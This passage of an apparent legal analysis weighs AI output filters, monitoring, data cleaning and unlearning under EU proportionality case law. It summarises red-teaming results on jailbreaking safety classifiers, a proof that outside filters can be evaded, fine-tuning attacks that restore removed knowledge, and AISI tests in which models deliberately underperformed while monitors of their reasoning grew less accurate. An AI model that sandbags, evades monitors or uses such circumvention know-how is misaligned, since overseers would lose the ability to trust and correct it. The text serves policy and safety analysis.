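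A filter that discourages most users may achieve little when one person getting past it can cause lasting damage. That person can make a fake nude of a classmate and send it to the whole school, whereas a film company loses comparatively little from one more illegal viewing.

**Lawful content.** The Court said in the Austrian case that measures must be "strictly targeted", and *Poland* requires a filter to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. These requirements conflict with effectiveness, since a stricter filter usually blocks more harmless requests too. For example, the image service might receive a million requests a month, including the 10,000 attempts to undress a real person in the earlier example. If the filter stops 9,800 of those attempts but also wrongly blocks 1% of the other 990,000 requests, it turns away 9,900 lawful ones. More than half of the requests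 it blocks are then lawful, even though about 99% of its decisions are correct.

No court has ruled on whether such a filter distinguishes adequately. A court would presumably ask what the refused lawful requests were for, because refusing a news photograph is more serious than refusing a swimwear advertisement. It would presumably also ask whether users could appeal to have a mistake corrected, which would make either refusal less serious.

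In *UPC Telekabel*, the company's freedom to choose its own measures was one reason the Court found the order compatible with fundamental rights. The duties in *Russmedia* are similar, because the law requires "appropriate" measures and lets the company choose them. A judge following these cases would order the image service to stop producing undressed pictures of real people, and let the developer decide whether to filter, retrain or do both.

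The value of that freedom depends on the options available. The Brussels court had also ordered a result, that customers be unable to exchange SABAM's music, and the Court of Justice treated this as an order to install a filter because Scarlet had no other way to comply. By the same logic, if no filter can achieve the result a judge demands of an AI developer, the judge has in effect ordered a change to the model and should justify the order on that basis.

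The Court has never said how much a company must spend. The 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property bars measures that are unnecessarily complicated or costly, and the Court held that Scarlet's filter broke this rule. But in the Austrian case it accepted that blocking a site might cost a significant amount and require difficult technical work, though the company could defend itself by showing that a further measure was unreasonable.

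Most large AI developers already run filters, so an order to keep or improve one would rarely be an unbearable sacrifice, whereas an order to retrain a leading model from scratch might be. The case law therefore usually favours filters on cost, although that depends on whether a developer may claim the same leniency as an internet access provider.

### How far the comparison holds

A developer has a weak claim to that leniency. The Court limited the sacrifices it would ask of Telekabel partly because the company was "not the author of the infringement". Telekabel did not make the films available, choose them or have any contract with those who did. The developer of an image generator selects the training data, trains the model and sells access to the results. The user contributes too, by uploading the photograph and asking for the picture, but a court could reasonably expect more from the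 developer than from a company that only connects people to the internet. In November 2025 a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI, not its users, was responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced.

The cases also concern companies that cannot remove the source of the problem. EU copyright law allows orders against intermediaries because they are often best placed to stop someone else's infringement. The site kino.to, for example, closed in June 2011 after German police moved against its operators, which did more than any block in Austria could have done. An AI developer controls both the source and the filter. The biggest gap in the analogy is that the Court has never had to decide whether a company that could remove the source may instead block what comes from it.

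Lawyers dispute whether the ban on general monitoring protects AI chatbots. The ban applies to companies that transmit or store information for others. The exemption for hosts, quoted in *Netlog*, covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", which does not obviously include a picture the model has just generated. The Court also held in *Papasavvas* (2014) that a newspaper publisher could not use the exemptions for its own website, because it knew what it published and controlled it. However, the user's instructions largely determine what the picture shows, and the service may store it in the user's account at the user's request. The developer also does not know about a particular picture before the model makes it, unlike an editor who publishes an article.

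The answer may differ between parts of the same service. A photograph that a user uploads is information provided by the user, so a law requiring the developer to inspect every stored upload looks similar to the order against Netlog. A law requiring the developer to inspect pictures the model generates looks more like a product-safety rule. This reading follows the wording of the directive, but the Court has not adopted it.

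A developer not protected by the ban on general monitoring could still challenge an order to monitor, because the Court in *Scarlet Extended* also relied on Charter rights that do not depend on whether a company is a host. Chatbot users have the same rights to data protection and to receive information as Scarlet's customers.

But relying on the ban carries a risk for a developer. The ban can defeat an order to monitor users, but retraining a model involves no monitoring. If a court accepted that a general output filter was unlawful monitoring, the developer would lose the cheaper alternative to changing the model, and the authority could more easily argue that retraining was necessary.

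The type of harm determines which judgment fits best. A publisher can supply the text of a novel for software to compare with the model's answers, which resembles the search for copies in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, at least for long passages. Every fake nude is a new picture, so there is nothing to compare it with. The filter must determine whether the picture shows a real person and whether that person agreed, which is closer to the check in *Russmedia*. This check is harder for an image service than for a marketplace, which can compare the advertiser's identity with the person in the advertisement. If the user of an image service uploads a photograph of someone else, knowing the user's identity does not show that the other person consented. Woods warns that even on a marketplace, identity checks could make anonymity difficult to maintain.

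*Russmedia* gives some support to changing the model. The Court held that the operator must build its checks into the design of the service, because the GDPR's duties begin when a company decides how it will process data. For an AI developer, that moment could come before training, when it can still remove data easily. But the judgment concerned checks on advertisements, and a filter designed into an AI service from the start might satisfy the same duty.

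### Upload filters and output filters

Some critics see filters on AI output as a return of the upload filters that Poland challenged. *From Upload to Output Filters* (De Cock, 2025) makes this argument against a draft of the code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The draft asked developers to make their best efforts to prevent "overfitting", so that systems built on their models would not generate copies of protected works. A model overfits when it follows its training examples too closely to cope well with new material. De Cock, who lobbies for technology companies and non-profit groups, feared that developers would have to build in an output filter to comply.

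De Cock thinks such a filter would be worse than an upload filter. People upload videos to the public, so a platform can judge at least part of the context. A chatbot usually answers one person in private, and whether the answer is a lawful parody or quotation may depend on what that person does with it later, after the filter has had to decide. If the user publishes something unlawful, existing copyright rules apply to the publication. She also objects to the draft's test of output that is "recognizably similar" to a protected work, which she thinks could extend copyright to imitations of an author's style.

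Her point about context is a good one, because the Court requires a filter to distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and an output filter often has less information for this than an upload filter. This is a reason to limit automatic blocking to long, nearly exact copies, where an exception is less likely to apply. It does not show that every output filter is unlawful. The Court upheld the rules that led to upload filters, with safeguards, and a legislature could attach the same safeguards to output filters.

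The privacy of a chat also matters less than De Cock suggests. She accepts that a private answer could still be an infringing copy, and a popular chatbot can give the same copy to many people. A chatbot's refusal usually restricts expression less than a blocked upload does. An upload filter can keep a finished parody from its audience, whereas a person whom a chatbot refuses can still write and publish the parody, although that helps little if they depend on the chatbot to write.

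De Cock's objection also applies to changing the model. The draft measure referred to overfitting, which is a property of the model, and is most naturally read as a call for better training. But a model trained or altered so that it cannot reproduce a poem cannot quote the poem for a critic either. A service that filters answers can tell the user when it blocks one and offer an appeal, as Article 17 requires of platforms. If the material is missing from the weights, the user gets a poorer answer and may never learn why.

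The final code, published in July 2025, dropped the reference to overfitting. Developers who sign it promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, and may choose between filtering the answers and changing the model.

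## Suitability: how well filters and monitoring work

A measure is suitable if it makes a real contribution to its aim, even if it sometimes fails. In *Michael Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the Court of Justice applied this rule to fingerprint matching, which was known to make mistakes. Schwarz wanted a German passport but refused to give the city of Bochum his fingerprints, as an EU regulation required. He argued that the matching was too inaccurate to stop people from using other people's passports, because it accepted some impostors and rejected some genuine holders.

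The Court replied that the method did not have to be wholly reliable. It was enough that checking fingerprints made an impostor significantly less likely to get through. The system would reject genuine holders only in exceptional cases, and a mismatch led officers to check the person more closely but did not automatically keep them out of the EU.

In 2022 the Court tolerated a much worse error rate. EU rules required airlines to send booking records to national authorities, whose software searched them for possible terrorists and serious criminals. Officials who reviewed the matches from 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six people flagged were false alarms. The Court still considered the system appropriate because it had identified some people who presented a risk, but added that its suitability essentially depended on officials checking the matches properly.

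Applying *Schwarz* to AI requires comparing a model with a filter to the same model without one. A filter that blocked only what the model would have refused anyway would contribute nothing, however many requests it stopped. The airline case suggests that a filter with many false alarms needs a reliable second check.

The Court sometimes also requires a national law that restricts free movement between member states to pursue its aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". *Consistency and Coherence as Conditions for Justification of Member State Measures*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, describes how this condition became more prominent in the 2000s. In *Hartlauer* (2009), the Court held that an Austrian rule was unsuitable because it required new outpatient dental clinics to show that the area needed them, but did not require the same of group practices offering the same treatment.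 A country that made hosted image services filter out nude pictures but ignored open-weight models might face the same objection. It could answer that the two need different rules, because nobody can make people keep a filter on a model they run at home.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary language. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

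*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that circumvents its safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a field. The participants had ten such questions and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on them. Nobody obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, nobody obtained more than six.

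Some harmful information got out, and the prototype refused substantially more requests than later versions. One report also appeared to show a completely successful attack, but the classifier itself had worked, and Anthropic traced the problem to a fault in how it had connected the classifier to the service. A regulator should therefore test the installed product as well as the filter.

The second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. The researchers tested it with automated attacks, including some types that were not used in training. The guarded system refused more than 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers also led the service to refuse an additional 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%.

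The 2025 design did worse in later testing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious breaks, meaning attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and finding one of these four took 27 hours on average. A company's statement that nobody has broken its filter therefore shows only that the attempts made so far have failed.

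Anthropic then built three replacements. The first uses a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. The second starts with a check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. The third keeps the two stages but replaces the first check with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (its internal numbers).

| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
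|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the last design and found one serious break. It took them 30 hours to find, and it did not work on all eight questions.

This is encouraging, but a single break is weak evidence of improvement. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious breaks. If breaks occur at random, there is roughly a 12% chance of seeing one or none even without any improvement. The paid testers may also not have been the most capable attackers. They found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage design without the probe, but experts outside the programme later found one with substantial effort.

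The fall in cost is much clearer. The table shows each design's cost relative to the older filter, not to the cost of running the model. If the older filter added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the version in the 2025 automated tests did, the newest would add about 1%, which a developer could hardly call an unbearable sacrifice.

### Harmless requests

The newest design flagged 0.05% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or one request in 2,000, in a month-long trial that began on 1 December 2025. Some of those requests were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake must be lower. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still wrongly flag several thousand of them.

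An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users the mistakes affect. Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins, so a filter can make no mistakes on their requests while regularly refusing a toxicologist. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. A court assessing how much lawful material a filter blocks would learn more from the refusal rate among scientists than from the overall rate.

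The two-stage design provides a second look. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier, and the full system flagged only 0.05%, so more than 99% of the traffic the probe sent on was allowed through. In *Schwarz*, too, a mismatch led to another check rather than an automatic refusal. But Anthropic's second check is another program, whereas the Court relied on human officials in the airline case. A developer that offered users a human review of refused requests would have a stronger defence, although a review that took two days would be little use to someone who needed the answer at once.

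### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic designed these tests and sells the product, so independent results matter. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) presents the main findings of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced systems. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested.

However, the effort they needed rose sharply. An expert took 10 minutes to make one leading system answer questions about biological misuse. A second system, released six months later, took more than seven hours, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, and the testers measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

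AISI attributes the progress only partly to filters. The extra layers of protection it credits include Anthropic's classifiers, but also safety training at OpenAI, which changes the model's weights. It also mentions faster discovery and repair of weaknesses. The seven hours therefore reflect both model-level and wrapper-level safeguards, and a developer could not cite them as proof that a filter alone was enough.

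Protection also varies widely by subject. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that, in AISI's work, jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

These differences depend mostly on what developers choose to do. AISI compared models' scores on a test of general ability with their resistance to attack and found that ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends largely on the effort and resources put into it. A developer with a weak filter would therefore struggle to argue that a better one is technically impossible, particularly if a competitor's filter works.

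*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested four leading models under identical conditions, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These estimates are useful to a court because they give some idea of who could afford to circumvent the safeguards. Having to spend $14,000 would deter nearly everyone who wanted a fake nude of a colleague, but not a well-funded terrorist group.

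Official figures may become harder to keep up to date. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the two companies would not let AISI test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. An EU regulator that cannot examine a model may have to rely on the developer's own figures, which is awkward if the developer is also defending the filter.

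All these results concern text, mostly about weapons or cyber attacks, so they provide little evidence about how well an image service can block fake nudes. AISI suggests that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the filter can be strict without getting in many people's way. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent fit that description, but pictures of people wearing very little have many harmless uses, from swimwear advertising to medical teaching. An image service would need its own tests, counting both the undressing attempts its filter stopped and the lawful pictures it blocked by mistake.

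### What an outside filter cannot catch

More effort will not necessarily close every gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves mathematically that certain filters cannot catch everything. These filters sit outside the model, have access only to its inputs and outputs, and have less computing power than the model.

The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions that some problems take more computation than an opponent has available. If these assumptions hold, there can be harmful messages that a powerful model can interpret but a weaker filter cannot tell apart from harmless ones. The filter must then either let the harmful messages through or block harmless ones too. The paper identifies such barriers for filters on both requests and answers. It concludes that developers cannot guarantee safe behaviour by relying on a filter separate from the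 model to judge what is safe.

This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof shows that undetectable messages can exist, but not how often users would send them or how many people could write one. It also does not cover a filter as powerful as the model, though running one on every request might double the cost of the service.

The proof also doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the model's internal numbers. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe did almost as well as a separate classifier. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The proof leaves open whether a probe can catch everything, and it doesn't establish that changing the model's weights would work better.

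The theorem would matter to a court mainly if a statute required a guarantee that a model would never produce certain material, because no outside filter of the type in the proof could give that guarantee. In *UPC Telekabel*, the Court of Justice required only that a block make access difficult and seriously discourage people, and a filter can do that even if it misses some messages.

### What monitoring adds

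A filter usually judges one exchange or conversation, while monitoring can cover an account's whole history. It is hard to infer a user's purpose from a single question about a toxin, but the purpose is much clearer if the user has reworded the question fifty times and been blocked most of those times. An operator can therefore act on a pattern even when no single request would justify a refusal.

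Monitoring is especially useful when a filter is already good, because breaking a good filter takes persistence. Anthropic's testers had permission to keep attacking for hundreds of hours. An ordinary user who did the same would have many requests blocked, and the operator could close the account before an attempt succeeded. The test results leave out this benefit, so they may understate how well the filter and monitoring work together. The benefit depends on how quickly the operator reacts and whether it recognises a banned user who comes back.

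Operators can also use monitoring to find what they need to repair. Anthropic redesigned its classifiers after testers exposed weaknesses in the 2025 version, and records of real misuse can expose weaknesses too. AISI points out that monitoring works only while the developer hosts the model.

Correction comes too late for some harms. If someone makes a nude picture of a classmate, closing their account may protect the next victim but doesn't undo the first picture. Monitoring is therefore clearly suitable if the aim is to stop repeat offenders, but it can prevent the first picture only by deterring people who know they may be watched.

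Developers also monitor AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Typically, a second AI model reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it plans. This monitoring may be getting less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI reports, based on its tests of models before their release, that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

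In 2025, AISI instructed models to underperform on purpose and tried to detect it. On small models, monitors that read only the answers and written reasoning became less accurate as the tasks became harder, while probes that read the model's internal numbers remained largely accurate. On a larger model with a more complex task, both became less accurate. A regulator that accepts monitoring as a suitable safeguard for an agent should therefore reassess it when the developer replaces the underlying model.

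### How the figures fit the legal test

Most filters that large developers run on hosted services would probably pass the suitability stage. *Schwarz* requires only a significant reduction, and Anthropic's 2025 classifiers stopped the great majority of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Even a filter that an expert can break in 10 minutes may stop many people who try once or twice and give up.

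A filter could still fail the suitability test in a few situations. If a system directly answers a certain type of malicious request, its filter does nothing to stop requests of that type, and good results on biological weapons would not help the developer defend the filter there. A filter published alongside open weights does little to stop the people who most want to misuse the model. A national law that required filters from some services but not from others posing the same risk could fail the test for inconsistency.

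The standard a filter has to meet also depends on what the authority has ordered. If the authority orders a filter, the court asks at the suitability stage whether the filter contributes to the aim, and the evidence will usually be enough to show that it does. If the authority orders retraining, the court asks that question about retraining instead. It considers the developer's filter only at the necessity stage, where the filter has to work as well as retraining would.

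## Necessity: whether changing the weights works better

A developer ordered to retrain a model can argue at the necessity stage that the order is unnecessary because a filter would burden the company less than retraining and keep the forbidden material from users equally well. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows from the necessity formula.

Both premises can be disputed. The claim about burden may hold for the developer but not for its users. The claim about effectiveness depends on what attackers can do, what the authority wants to prevent and which change to the model it is considering.

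### Whose burden counts

The developer is right about its own costs when the model is already finished, because retraining is so expensive. Filtering the data before training takes far less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues cleaned the data for their *Deep Ignorance* models in about a day and a half on 80 chips, and their classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training did. Anthropic's newest filter adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, by the estimate given earlier, for as long as the service exists. A developer can therefore object much more convincingly to an order to retrain an existing model than to a rule about models it has yet to train.

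Users have different interests. A filter has to read every request, and monitoring keeps a record of those requests. Someone who discusses an illness with a chatbot and never asks for anything forbidden might prefer a model that cannot produce the forbidden material, because then nobody needs to monitor the conversation. A toxicologist might prefer the filter, because a human reviewer can overturn a refusal but cannot restore knowledge missing from the weights.

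The privacy argument for retraining works only if the monitoring would then stop, and often it wouldn't. A company that removes knowledge of biological weapons from a model will still want to watch for fraud and hacking. OpenAI cleans its image generator's training data and also monitors users. A court should ask which monitoring would end if the developer changed the model.

A safeguard can also burden the people it protects. A filter may need to keep the material it blocks. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of Facebook, which once asked people to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could find and remove copies. Unlearning also carries privacy risks. Marino and colleagues warn that forgetting a record too thoroughly can reveal that it was in the training data, and that removing some people's records can expose information about others.

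The necessity formula cannot rank two measures when neither is milder for everyone. A developer's challenge proposing a filter with monitoring instead of retraining should therefore fail at this stage if users would be worse off. A challenge by users proposing retraining instead of monitoring should fail too, unless the court counts only the challenger's rights.

The developer could strengthen its claim about burden by offering a filter that stores nothing. But this would weaken its claim about effectiveness, because it could no longer use monitoring to catch the persistent attackers who eventually get past a filter.

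### Cleaning the training data

O'Brien and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for changing the model. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, to test whether excluding text about dangerous biology from the training data keeps that knowledge out of the model. They tested the models with fairly harmless questions, used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons.

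A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. Software searched every training document for these terms, and about 92% of the documents passed. A classifier trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples then screened the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set.

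The cleaned models scored no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the removed topics. The cleaned models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights), whereas other researchers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred. For comparison, the researchers also tested circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the cleaned models.

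The researchers admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material, since the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Cleaning the training data can remove harmless documents, much as a filter can block harmless requests. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

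One way to waste less is to remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. A small classifier labelled each token, and training ignored the medical ones. In one version, they were also replaced with a blank marker. With replacement, the largest model, at 1.8 billion weights, handled medical text about as well as a model trained on the full data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a far smaller effect, equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little in biology, and showed no visible loss in other subjects. The effect also grew with model size, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger.

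Shilov and colleagues had a different solution to bad labels. They reserved a small part of the network for biology and let the examples labelled as biology adjust only that part. After training they set its weights to zero. Biology that the labels had missed tended to collect in the reserved part as well, so it disappeared too. The method needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability. They tried it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and measured how much biology text it took to bring the knowledge back:

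| Method | Tokens needed to restore biology |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Removing biology articles | 85 million |
| Removing biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million |
| Reserved part set to zero | 92 million |

Developers can also make a model worse at a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on cleaned data and added training steps that made it worse at medical text. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the medical knowledge as with cleaned data alone.

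These durability figures may be less solid than they look. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing any of their answers. This took little computation and needed no extra data. In a short fine-tuning run, the rewritten cleaned model then matched the uncleaned model on the attack's own training questions. On questions outside the attack, it scored 54%, compared with 60% for the uncleaned model and 45% for the cleaned model without the rewriting. So more than half of the original gap came from the particular form of the weights. The experiment used only three runs per condition and stopped after about 300 steps, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000.

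They also prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. One of their examples is a model with a single weight, *a*. The input *X* is either +1 or −1, the right answer is *X*, and the model answers *aX*. If *a* is 0, the model always answers 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. But its error is

½(a − 1)²

and one adjustment of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, after which every answer is right. Rosati and colleagues accept that removal can still be useful. A regulator can treat cleaned data as a reason to expect ignorance, but should not promise anyone that the ignorance will last.

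These results also apply to retraining a finished model, which differs only in timing and price. A developer might have to retrain more than once if more people asked it to remove their data, although it could collect many requests and handle them in one run.

Most of the evidence on durability concerns attackers who can fine-tune the model, which users of a hosted service can't do unless the company sells fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* reports that, against prompts alone, cleaning generally did better than circuit breaking when the attack text was automatically generated, but did worse when the attacker put 16 worked examples in the prompt. For a hosted service, cleaning's greatest advantage, its durability against fine-tuning, therefore matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the company later publishes them.

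### Unlearning

Unlearning promises a similar result without the cost of retraining. Most methods use two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write the usual goal as a score that training tries to reduce:

L = L_forget + λ L_keep

The first term falls as the model stops reproducing what it should forget. The second rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training on the text to forget, so each adjustment makes the model less likely to produce it. This can easily damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. Another common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to the text to forget towards random noise while keeping its response to other text steady.

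Such methods often suppress material without removing it because the score measures how the model responds, and a small change to the weights can alter the response while leaving most of what produced it in place. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense (2026)*, a survey, distinguishes suppressed behaviour, weakened knowledge and removal, and classifies most methods based on this kind of training as suppressing behaviour.

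When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned an unlearned model on medical text, its performance recovered almost immediately. At their largest model size, it needed 13 times fewer tokens to recover than a model trained with the medical tokens removed. But it needed only 1.5 times fewer than a model trained with whole medical documents removed, so this cruder filtering is not always much more durable than unlearning.

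Newer methods have not solved the problem. *BLADE (2026)* presents a method that outperformed seven others in a test of forgetting, but its forgetting also weakened when the researchers trained the model on the forgotten text again. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning (2026)* resists such training better than three older methods but still falls short of retraining the model from scratch without the text.

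Unlearning costs far less than retraining, but a court should look closely at what it achieves. On a hosted service, an unlearning method that only suppresses answers does much the same job as an output filter and is usually harder to correct. An order to use such a method could well fail the necessity test if the developer's filter works as well and burdens users no more.

### What a model can work out or look up

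Even after perfect removal, a model may be able to use its remaining knowledge to rebuild what was removed. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs of the character.

Facts have the same problem. If unlearning removes the fact that Anna is Ben's mother but leaves the fact that Ben is Anna's son, the model can still infer the first from the second. *Making LLMs Truly Forget (2026)* cites several studies in which erased facts survived through such logical links, and calls for "deep" unlearning that also cuts the links. This means removing more, and the developer has to decide where to stop. For example, high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but few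 people would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry.

Zhao and colleagues used unlearning to suppress 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network, in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. To measure how much the models could rebuild, they set programming tasks that required the algorithms and let the models test their code and try again. Without hints, at least one model rediscovered 11 of the 20. With step-by-step hints, two of the models rediscovered all 20.

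The result is ambiguous because unlearning may have left traces, so the models could have remembered some of the algorithms they seemed to rediscover. But the nine algorithms that no model found were mostly the more complicated ones, and any remaining traces weren't enough to recover them. Removal therefore seems to work best for knowledge that is hard to derive. These models were also small by current standards, and a stronger one would presumably rediscover more.

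A model can also use information it doesn't remember if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The cleaned models did well, as did the uncleaned one. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no safeguard worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues observe that a person who can find the dangerous text online gains little from a model that finds it for them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* describes a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs the difficult parts explained. A model without the recipe in its weights could still explain it well. The objection to removal seems stronger in this case because language models are especially good at explaining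 difficult text.

The same weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could clean a hosted model and then give trusted users access to a database of the sensitive material. The toxicologist would keep most of the benefit, and everyone else would use a model that had never learned the material. That would make a rule requiring cleaning considerably less restrictive.

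The image service is in the worst position because the user supplies the photograph, so cleaning cannot remove the victim's face from the request. Cleaning can make the model worse at drawing naked bodies, but only by making it worse at drawing all of them, including those that art students and medical illustrators want to draw.

### Checking that a model has forgotten

An authority that claims changing the weights works better than filtering needs a way to show it. Cleaning the training data is the easiest change to check, at least before training. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that a training dataset behaves much like a database, so an inspector can search it for material that should have been removed. The inspector must also confirm that the developer trained the model on that dataset. *TrustErase (2026)* proposes that a verification authority carry out the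 initial training and issue secret keys that it can later compare with the weights. This would not help with models that companies have already trained, and it is hard to imagine a leading developer handing over its training runs.

Checking a finished model is harder. The obvious method, asking it about the forgotten material, can mislead. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning (2026)* warns that a model that no longer answers may have changed very little inside. More direct inspection requires access to the weights, so an outsider who can only chat with the model can't distinguish unlearning from a good filter.

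Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, treat the check as a statistical test. They start from the formal definition of unlearning given earlier, in which ε and δ measure how far unlearning may depart from retraining. Suppose an auditor has a test that a properly retrained model fails with probability α. It follows from the definition that an unlearned model fails with probability

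P(fail) ≤ e^ε × α + δ

Let α be 1% and δ be 0. If ε is 0.1, the unlearned model fails at most about 1.1% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes it from a retrained one. If the company did a poor job and ε is 3, the limit rises to about 20%, so a single test will still usually miss the problem.

The auditor in Lin and colleagues' scheme therefore runs several independent tests and declares a breach if the model fails any of them. If each test has a 20% chance of detecting the poor job, an auditor who runs ten would catch it about 89% of the time, but would also wrongly accuse about 10% of companies that had retrained properly. A regulator would need to check again before imposing the scheme's fine and corrective unlearning.

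Companies have a reason to make a model forget data less thoroughly than they should, because forgetting harms its performance. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the damage is proportional to η²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to be forgotten and a smaller ε means more thorough forgetting. Forgetting twice as much data does four times the damage, and halving ε doubles it. The formula comes from theory about much simpler models than today's chatbots, so the exact proportions may not carry over, but the incentive probably does. Lin and colleagues also find that an auditor gets better value by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret.

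Proof of deletion can also conflict with privacy, since evidence that a record was removed may reveal that it was once there. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs (2026)* tested eleven methods and found none that made the model forget well while also preserving its other abilities, hiding whose data it was trained on and giving verifiable evidence of deletion. It proposes leaving a signal that an auditor with internal access can detect but people who see only the outputs cannot. This again requires the company to let auditors inspect its model.

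Relearning speed may be the most practical test for now. The regulator, or a laboratory working for it, fine-tunes the model on the material it was meant to forget and compares its progress with that of a model that never saw the material. If the first model learns much faster, the developer probably suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Given the work of Rosati and colleagues, the laboratory should also try rewriting the weights in ways that take little compute before it trusts a finding of slow relearning.

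A filter is easier to test from outside. A regulator can open an account, send requests and count what gets through. If an authority has measured a filter's failures but has no comparable measurement for the model change it wants to order, it will struggle to show necessity under strict review, though perhaps not under the lenient standard of *Fedesa*.

### Which works better, and when both count as one measure

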